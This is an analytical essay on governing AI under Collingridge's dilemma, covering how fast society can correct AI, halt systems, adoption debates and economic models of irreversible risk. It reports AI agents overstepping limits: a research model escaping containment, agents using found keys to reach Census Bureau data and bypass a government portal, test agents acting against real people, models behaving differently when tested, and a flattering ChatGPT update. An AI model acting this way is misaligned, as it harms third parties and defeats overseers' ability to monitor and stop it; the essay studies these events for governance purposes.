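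Collingridge argued in his defence that people can judge how flexible a system is by examining the system alone. This seems right. An engineer can see from the plans how long a power station will take to build and how much money will be lost if it never runs, and can rank the designs accordingly. But the engineer cannot work out from the plans how much extra to pay for the most flexible design, so Croy's objection to using corrigibility as the only test still holds.

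Croy would settle for having some corrigible options among those under development. He also points out that people usually know something about a technology's effects before it is too late to change it. For example, people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of cars. A mixture of options works well for electricity, since a country can run small power stations alongside a large one. It works less well when one of the options could do irreversible harm, because the safer options would not undo it.

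Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, worry that strict use of Collingridge's criteria could stop people developing new technologies at all. They also criticize him for not clearly defining "early" and "late". The distinction is difficult to apply to AI because a new model is at an early stage while the industry around it already has data centres, suppliers and customers. A company can retrain the model much more easily than a country can reconsider its dependence on the industry.

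Genus and Stirling mostly criticize Collingridge's readers. Writers on "responsible innovation", a movement to consider the public interest while research is still under way, often cite the dilemma but pay little attention to what he said about scale, expert bias or flexible design. Something similar happens in writing about AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) correctly notes that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, but presents his solution as governance that adapts to new evidence. He also wanted the technology itself to be easy to change. Genus and Stirling do fault Collingridge on accountability, because he never explained how to decide which people a technology affects or how to give them real influence.

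### When knowledge and power coincide

Governments have controlled many technologies reasonably well despite the dilemma. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2016) asks what made this possible. Often the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. A new kind of factory still burns fuel and releases pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators know roughly what to look for. They may still act late, as they did with car exhaust, but acting late is acceptable only if the damage builds up slowly and nature can recover.

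Nuclear power and civil aviation succeeded under different conditions. Serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so engineers have little experience with them. But the facilities are few or highly standardised, skilled organisations run them, and almost everyone agrees that safety rules should be strict. Operators can therefore add several layers of protection without knowing exactly which one they will need.

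Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest example of his dilemma, while Parson considers its safety record a remarkable success. Parson cites estimates of about 4,000 early deaths from the radiation released at Chernobyl and 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely, but the comparison would hold even with a large error. The comparison does not fully answer Collingridge, because a country can run its reactors safely for decades and still wish it had bought something cheaper and easier to replace.

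Scientific research can also be easy to control, because public agencies pay for much of it and can stop it. This helped during the pause on recombinant DNA research, and when a few physicists thought new particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Both kinds of experiment went ahead after a review and nothing terrible happened, though Parson concedes that this might have been luck.

Control has been slower and more contentious when scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use. For example, manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons for decades before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Control is also difficult when the harm depends mostly on how people use a technology, as with smartphones, or when one name covers many different things. Parson puts AI in this last group. A law against "AI" could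 easily cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones.

For these harder cases, Parson recommends early controls, sometimes on research itself, that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more. Technical agencies would need more authority to do this, and Parson acknowledges that elected bodies would lose some of theirs.

The largest AI training runs, like nuclear power, take place at a few sites under expert supervision. But there is much less agreement that AI needs strict control than that nuclear power does. Developers also cannot yet give the numerical assurances of reliability that regulators often require in older safety-critical industries.

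### How easily people can correct AI

A model that runs on its developer's own computers is in some ways very easy to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company began restoring the old version three days after the release and finished about a day later. With a smaller service, engineers can often switch back within hours, much faster than anyone could replace a faulty power station.

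Finding the mistake is harder. OpenAI's tests did not catch the flattery, although a few testers had felt that something was slightly off. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models trained to sound warm. These models made errors such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well as other models on standard tests. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. AI developers have nothing to measure most of the behaviour that worries them as dependably as a power station's gauges measure temperature and pressure, and power station engineers know which readings are dangerous.

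Restoring an old model also does not undo what the new one did. If an agent has leaked a customer's records, they stay leaked, and any faulty code it wrote remains in other companies' products until somebody finds it.

Training very large models gets a mixed result on Collingridge's criteria. A training run takes months, and a company can use the same data centre for a different model afterwards, so it loses much less from a failure than the owner of an unusable reactor does. But the cost of the largest runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if that continues, leaving fewer companies able to afford a different approach. A handful of models already support services in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault could affect all of these services at once. Buying from several developers offers some protection, but less than it seems to, because separately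 trained models can share weaknesses. Collingridge's advice would favour smaller runs, with tests between them and more variety in how developers build their models.

Customers can become entrenched too. Suppose a company builds its customer service around one supplier's model. It writes software and instructions to suit that model, and perhaps lets go of the staff who did the work before. If the supplier then changes or withdraws the model, the company has to adapt on the supplier's timetable. It could keep a second supplier ready and retain a few people who can do the job, but it would pay for this every month, and competitors who took the risk would have lower costs until something went wrong.

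Individual users can also become attached to a model. Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 was technically easy for OpenAI, but so many people objected that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

Open-weight models are the hardest to correct. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. A website can delete its copy, but the developer cannot recall the others or make anyone install a fix, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. A power station is a single plant in a fixed place, so a government can order its owners to shut it down. Austria could leave its reactor at Zwentendorf switched off for the same reason.

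Yet open weights do well on some of Collingridge's other criteria. More researchers can look for flaws in them, and a company that runs its own copy does not depend on a supplier. A developer can keep some of these benefits by releasing a model to larger and larger groups and publishing the weights only if no serious problem appears. This gives people a chance to find mistakes while they can still correct them. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, people will have less than a year to prepare before it appears in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

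### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to arrive. A government that acts too early may adopt rules that do not work or even cause harm. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it leaves people exposed to the risks.

This differs usefully from Collingridge's version because it also covers bad rules, which can become entrenched too. Some laws, for instance, place extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a model below the limit may be more capable than lawmakers expected. Legislation typically takes years to draft and negotiate, and correcting it may take years more.

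Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of that year, the figure had risen to about a working week. The two figures may be based on different standards of reliability, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

A United Nations scientific panel also warned in July 2026 that governments may miss their chance to act if they wait for clear evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The two warnings are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the panel.

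The dilemma is sharpest for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that most of the events this would require are only weakly plausible. That may mean the danger is small, or that it is too early to see it. Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of the probability, which is p in the power station example. The paper concludes that governments cannot rely on estimates of probability alone and should keep monitoring the abilities that could make loss of control possible.

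*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure about, monitor the results and revise their controls. This is close to Collingridge's advice, provided that the public body can still change the system as well as the controls. If a tax office has signed a ten-year contract with one AI supplier and no longer employs anyone who can process a return by hand, it may have to keep using the system even after finding a serious fault.

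## Is AI being deployed faster than society can control it?

The tax office in that example would have years to notice its mistake. Some AI systems leave people far less time, because an agent can post private records to the open internet within seconds and nobody can take them back. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people may be too slow to control a fast machine, just as a driver may see a wall, brake and still hit it.

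Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, disagreed with the many people who believed that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, so they could always step in. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The programmer could probably have worked out the reason for every move eventually, but only after the game was over. Wiener expected that people would also understand machines with more important tasks too late to intervene.

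An off switch would not be enough either. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because the body no longer senses its own position. Likewise, the owner of an automated bottle factory could stop it on any day but might still go bankrupt because nobody noticed in time that the warehouse was filling with unsellable bottles.

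### The argument step by step

Wiener was mostly writing about one machine and its operator. People who worry about AI now make a similar argument about whole societies, which goes roughly like this:

1. People control a machine only if they can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm happens.
2. AI systems are quickly becoming able to do more, including more harm.
3. Developers put new systems to use soon after they have built them.
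4. Laws, methods of oversight and ways of stopping a system improve more slowly.
5. Nobody makes developers wait until the controls are ready.

If all of this is true, people will be too late to correct more and more of what AI does.

"Faster" is vague here because capability, deployment and adoption move at different speeds. Capability is what the best systems can do in tests, deployment is when developers put them into real use, and adoption is how many people then use them and for how much of their work. There is no common unit for comparing any of these with how fast a parliament acts. For a particular harm, it is easier to compare the date when a system could first cause it with the date when somebody could first prevent it.

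### Capability and deployment

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. In September 2026 it calculated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. Capability is clearly growing quickly and may be speeding up, though one record is weak evidence of acceleration. The index is less useful for judging danger, because a model can gain five points by improving at mathematics without becoming better at breaking into computers.

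A developer with a popular product can deploy a new model within weeks, since it only has to switch its customers over. It can also decide to wait. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. By 17 November, Epoch AI was already comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Fable 5.2 on real work. Those seven weeks may have been enough to fix the problem, but OpenAI itself decided what counted as a fix.

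A system can also do harm before customers can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's precautions during research, during use by its own staff and after public release. A Japanese article on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model can already reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code once staff start using it. In one research project, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, too many for any team of people to read everything they did as they worked.

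### How fast lawmakers move

The European Union's AI Act shows how long legislation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a language model. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft lacked. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August, although the Commission could not fine those developers for another year. The main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were not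 ready.

From proposal to duty, that makes six years and eight months. The postponement alone accounts for sixteen months. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, then over those sixteen months it will grow by a factor of

2^(16/3.6) ≈ 22

The trend may not last that long. But even if each doubling took twice as long, the tasks would more than quadruple in length before the duties applied.

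Passing a new law is one of the slowest things a government does, but officials can sometimes use an old one. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company withdrew the service there for about a month. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and had a final version in force by August. So governments can keep up with a new product when they want to. Italy could act quickly partly because an existing privacy law covered the complaint, but that law is little help in deciding what a developer should have to prove before training an agent that might escape its test environment.

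### Whether anyone can see what models do

Regulators also need to know what models are doing. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let the institute's researchers monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

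Some controls have improved a great deal. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The search took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Controls therefore don't always fall behind, although the testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried. But jailbreaks are attacks by users, and better defences against them do not help much when an agent goes beyond its instructions without any encouragement.

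Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", in which a model has aims its developers did not intend. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

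A safety argument that relies on a model's limits stops working as models improve, so somebody has to write and check a new one before people start using each more capable model. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own safety argument, that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks of AI that does AI research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

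For its October review, METR had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For the November review, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. Outside reviewers' access to information is therefore improving, but they still depend on the company's permission.

The British institute, AISI, has had trouble with agents too. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, then resumed most of its work around the end of September. Pausing was surely the right decision, but it meant that for some weeks the institute was not running those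 tests on any models.

### Stopping a system in time

People can sometimes control machines that act faster than they do by building automatic safeguards in advance. In May 2010, automated trading programs helped cause a "flash crash" in American share prices, which *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes as a trillion-dollar crash over about 36 minutes. At the worst moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

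This partly answers Wiener. The exchange's operators had decided beforehand what should trigger the brake, so they didn't have to understand the crash while it was happening. But a misbehaving agent is much harder to recognise than a falling price. Somebody must also be able to impose the brake on everyone, and Whittlestone and Clarke point out that two armies with automated weapons would have no equivalent of the exchange with authority over both.

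On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training in a restricted environment sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the company's second halt in three months and reported that OpenAI expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

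In November OpenAI described a new central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Researchers no longer have to build a stop function into each of their own programs, because the halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models. 日本時事新聞 adds that the delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, and that frontier research models stop even if the halt system itself breaks down. Here is the September incident again, with the new halting time put in:

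| Step | 20 September 2026 | With the new halt system |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert | up to 15 minutes | up to 15 minutes |
| A person acknowledges it | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| The run stops | 2 hours 30 minutes | up to 35 seconds |
| Total | up to 2 hours 48 minutes | under 19 minutes |

This assumes that the person gives the order at once. OpenAI has also set jobs to stop automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which would save the three minutes if it works next time. Either way, nearly all of the remaining delay is the time it takes to notice the problem, and an agent could copy a lot of records in a quarter of an hour. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and the table gives a small example.

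The halt system covers research on OpenAI's own computers. It cannot recall an open-weight model or stop another developer's agents. Deciding to switch off a model that thousands of businesses rely on would also be much harder than deciding to end an experiment, even if the shutdown took the same 35 seconds.

Developers can gain more control over their AI systems by spending more on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company admitted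 that it could not yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. If every developer followed this rule strictly, training would have to wait for the controls, but for now OpenAI both writes the rule and judges whether it has followed it.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that society has much more time than all this suggests. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects could be large, as electricity's were, but they see it as a tool people can keep control of. They expect it to change society only as fast as people and organisations can change.

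Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products that engineers build with it, such as an AI code editor, and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations and habits. Electric power took decades to get through that last stage. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained a great deal once they had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor, which also meant reorganising the work and training people to do it.

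Test scores can make AI adoption look faster than it is. A model that passes the bar exam can answer exam questions, but lawyers' daily work is different. And where mistakes are dangerous, hospitals and regulators want evidence before they rely on a new system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect adoption in such fields to trail capability by decades. If they are right, slow adoption gives society a kind of control, because hospitals that wait can learn from the ones that went first, and lawmakers can watch both.

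Narayanan and Kapoor also think that engineers have better ways to control AI than asking a person to approve every action, such as auditing a system, restricting what it can access and installing circuit breakers like the one in Chicago. More and more people's jobs would then be to direct and check AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policy focus on resilience, which is society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They worry that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for instance by leaving it in the hands of a few companies.

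Figures from late 2026 support much of this. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December show that about a quarter of American businesses use AI, although the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 per cent of companies saw any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. AI capability rose quickly over the same period, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and adoption move at different speeds.

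However, surveys like these count people and firms, and a single employee can now run many agents. The Census figures count a firm that runs agents all night the same as one where someone occasionally asks a chatbot for help with a letter.

A more serious difficulty is that adoption figures describe only people who have chosen to use AI, while others can suffer the consequences too. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's agents used developer keys they had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, and that another agent got past the restrictions on a government portal in Australia. Neither agency had to adopt AI for this to happen. Similarly, a hospital that is slow to adopt AI avoids its own mistakes with it but is still exposed to agents that others run.

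*AI is not normal technology*, a reply by the blogger oliviahelens, argues that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is not just like earlier technologies. oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market up to 2035. The objection is strongest for AI research. AI companies have adopted their own agents much faster than most other businesses have adopted AI agents, and if those agents speed up the development of the next models, capability could grow very quickly while national adoption figures barely moved.

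A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about superintelligence does not extend to laws about existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Lawmakers who accept the argument still have those harms to address.

### Losing control without any single failure

Slow adoption is less reassuring if adoption itself is the danger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies without a rogue model or a sudden jump in capability.

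Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that economies and governments need people. Shops sell coffee that ordinary customers can afford because those customers earn wages, and they earn wages because employers need their work. About 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. A government that depends on taxes from those wages has good reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them.

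Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Employers have another reason to switch to AI, because they have to follow safety standards and pay social contributions for human workers, with few comparable costs for AI. Students see less point in spending years learning a profession, so eventually fewer people are able to take the work back. Strikes and boycotts become less effective as wages shrink. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies, which can spend some of their profits on influencing policy and public opinion.

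People could lose influence even while the economy grows. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people remain well off but decide less and less of what happens. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Wiener thought that control becomes difficult whenever two parties work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. A person cannot react to something a machine does in a second. People also struggle to react to a change that takes fifty years, because there may never be a day when anyone has to decide about it.

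The argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If people remain better at some important work, or customers want a person to do it, workers keep some bargaining power. Past machines generally made workers more productive, and new jobs appeared. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks, while AI could also do the new jobs. Adoption figures can't show who is right, but with 16 per cent of American employees using AI daily, this replacement has hardly begun.

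The theory that governments look after their citizens only because they need their work is also doubtful. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still among the most democratic countries in the world. Some of the Gulf monarchies fit the theory better, since their rulers need little tax from their citizens and allow them little say in government. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so good institutions can apparently survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norwegians still had jobs, and nobody knows whether those institutions would survive if people had no work.

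A more hopeful objection is that people with honest and capable AI advisers would foresee the danger and vote to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues do not think it is enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend, because companies would still face the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes. That seems right about companies, but this pressure constrains a government less, since it can tax AI or reserve certain decisions for people, and can apply the same rule to every company in the country.

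Gradual disempowerment would be difficult to detect, because the economy could be growing whether or not it was happening. Labour's share of national income and the share of taxes that comes from wages would be better indicators than growth. A government could track both, and ask hospitals and banks how long they could keep working if their AI stopped, without having a settled view about superintelligence.

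### Which systems the argument fits

There is strong evidence that AI capability is growing quickly and that new legislation is slow. Other controls have a mixed record. Monitoring is getting harder, but safeguards against jailbreaks have improved and OpenAI can halt a research run far sooner than before. Developers do not always deploy a model as soon as they can, but nobody in the United States makes them wait. OpenAI made its own decisions to pause and delay, and Condon reports that President Trump said in the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

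Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument when it comes to narrow tools. A program that screens job applicants spreads one employer at a time, and regulators have time to examine its decisions. The EU's delay still leaves applicants without the new protections until December 2027. But regulators can catch up, because the program will not have changed fundamentally by the time the law applies.

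Mass biometric surveillance does not depend much on speed either. Police forces buy the cameras and databases over several years, so a legislature has time to object. Because the state usually deploys the system, citizens need a way to control their government more than they need it to act faster.

Wiener's warning fits autonomous agents much better. They act within minutes, they can affect people who never agreed to use them, and they are becoming harder to monitor. Automatic stops and strict limits on access will help, but OpenAI's experience in September shows that even a leading developer can get these safeguards wrong. There may be nobody who can stop an open-weight agent.

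The argument is strongest for systems that automate AI research. Companies can use them without having customers, so slow adoption does not delay their use, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies. METR published its judgement about the early warning threshold on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it applied to, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later.

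## How fast, and in what order, should a society go when a mistake cannot be undone?

A developer can release a new model at once or hold it back while people outside the company study it. Holding it back delays its benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on whether people could undo the damage if the model turned out to be harmful.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 10. On average, deploying it now is worth

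0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

Now suppose that people could wait until they knew which case held, and that the delay would cost them a tenth of the gain. They would deploy the system only if it was good, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 9 = 7.2

and they should wait. But if they could reverse most of the harm, so that a bad system cost them only 2, deploying now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, and they should go ahead. With these odds, waiting is better whenever the loss is more than 4.

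The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked this out for wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A government can dam a valley later, but it cannot restore one it has flooded. If the government may learn more about the valley's value, it should be more reluctant to build, even if it does not mind taking risks. Economists call this extra reason to wait "quasi-option value".

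The example also suggests how much people should give up to make a decision corrigible, in Collingridge's sense. Being able to reverse the harm raises the best available result from 7.2 to 7.6. If securing that ability would lower the result by more than 0.4, people would do better to wait.

### What people learn only by using a system

All this assumes that people learn the truth while they wait. If they learn nothing, deploying later is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, which is worse than deploying at once. Much of what people know about AI has come from using it. OpenAI, for instance, might not have learned much about its 2025 update that flattered users by delaying the release another month.

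Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, therefore distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. People can combine the two by starting small. In the example, suppose that waiting alone teaches nothing, but that a trial with a tenth of the users would show whether the system is good. Those users get the benefit during the delay, so a good system is worth 9.1. What a bad one costs depends on whether the harm stays within the trial:

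| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Deploy to everyone now | 6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 5.2 |
| Trial, where a bad system does a tenth of the harm | 7.08 |
| Trial, where a bad system does all of the harm | 5.28 |

A trial works well for a program that screens job applicants, because a faulty program harms only the people it screens during the trial. It works badly for an agent that could copy itself out of the test, because a single escaped copy may be enough to cause harm that cannot be undone.

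Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator raises or holds the cap as evidence comes in. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, and that the company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about the harm or gains more from success. They prove that the speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. Roughly, this is because such a company is too keen to go ahead, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has a good reason, and society loses nothing by letting it.

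They also prove that this is the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway through. But the regulator has to set the cap using its own knowledge, which for new AI models comes mostly from developers. They also assume that harm grows with scale, so the result gives little assurance about a system that could do all its damage in the first trial.

### Adopting a technology sector by sector

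In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask when each sector of the economy should switch to a technology like AI. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but nobody knows whether it will turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might find that language models harm learning and still be unable to get rid of them.

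Let N and O be what a sector produces in a year with the new and the old technology, and suppose that a disaster would do yearly damage of d times N. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, it should switch once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching, and the right side is the expected loss. μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The expression in square brackets is the value of everything the sector would lose, where ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies.

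As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent. Sectors should therefore adopt the new technology in order of how much damage a disaster would do there, starting with the least, and adoption should speed up towards the end.

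The faster a new technology improves, the more slowly society should usually adopt it. Suppose that d is 3 in some sector and that both technologies produce 1 unit a year at the start. Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4 per cent and growth of 2 per cent for the old technology. If the new one grows by 2.6 per cent a year, the loss in the square brackets is about 193 units. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the loss is 1,050, because a more capable technology also does more damage and the damage keeps growing. The benefits of a fast-growing technology lie mostly in the distant future, so a delay of a few years gives up relatively little of them. If half of sectors cannot switch back, this one should switch after about 35 years in the slower case and about 48 in the faster one. Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one.

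The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, so faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner there. The result also depends heavily on growth being close to the discount rate, and here growth is 3.8 per cent and the discount rate is 4 per cent.

The delays are long largely because of the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. If it would take two years, the same equations give full adoption in under 12 years at the slower growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman also treat the new technology as a single thing that people learn more about every year. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and people can infer much less about the next model from a year without disaster from the current one. Acemoglu and Lensman further assume that people learn at the same rate however many sectors have switched, though they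 acknowledge that people might learn more by trying the technology in a few sectors first.

The argument about companies does not depend on these figures. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt AI too early. The wrong sectors may also adopt it first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for a social network. A uniform tax on AI would delay everyone but leave the order unchanged. A separate tax for each sector could fix the order if officials knew how much damage AI could do in each. If they knew less, they could let the safer sectors adopt freely and keep the most dangerous ones closed until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some rule of this kind always improves on leaving companies alone.

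### Growth against extinction

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a society that adopts the technology too early ends up poorer but survives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long, if at all, people should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone.

They should continue until

v(c) = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v(c) is how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption, c. Americans' behaviour implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, g/δ is 10, so they should run the AI until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. At a 2 per cent risk, g/δ is only 5 and they should never start.

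How long v(c) takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. Then, with today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. This takes 40 years, with about a one in three chance of extinction in that time. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. Then v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57 per cent richer. In that case society should stop after four and a half years, having run an extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

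Jones also works out the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking for different rewards. Here people value the future somewhat less than the present, and have a life expectancy of 100 years without AI:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

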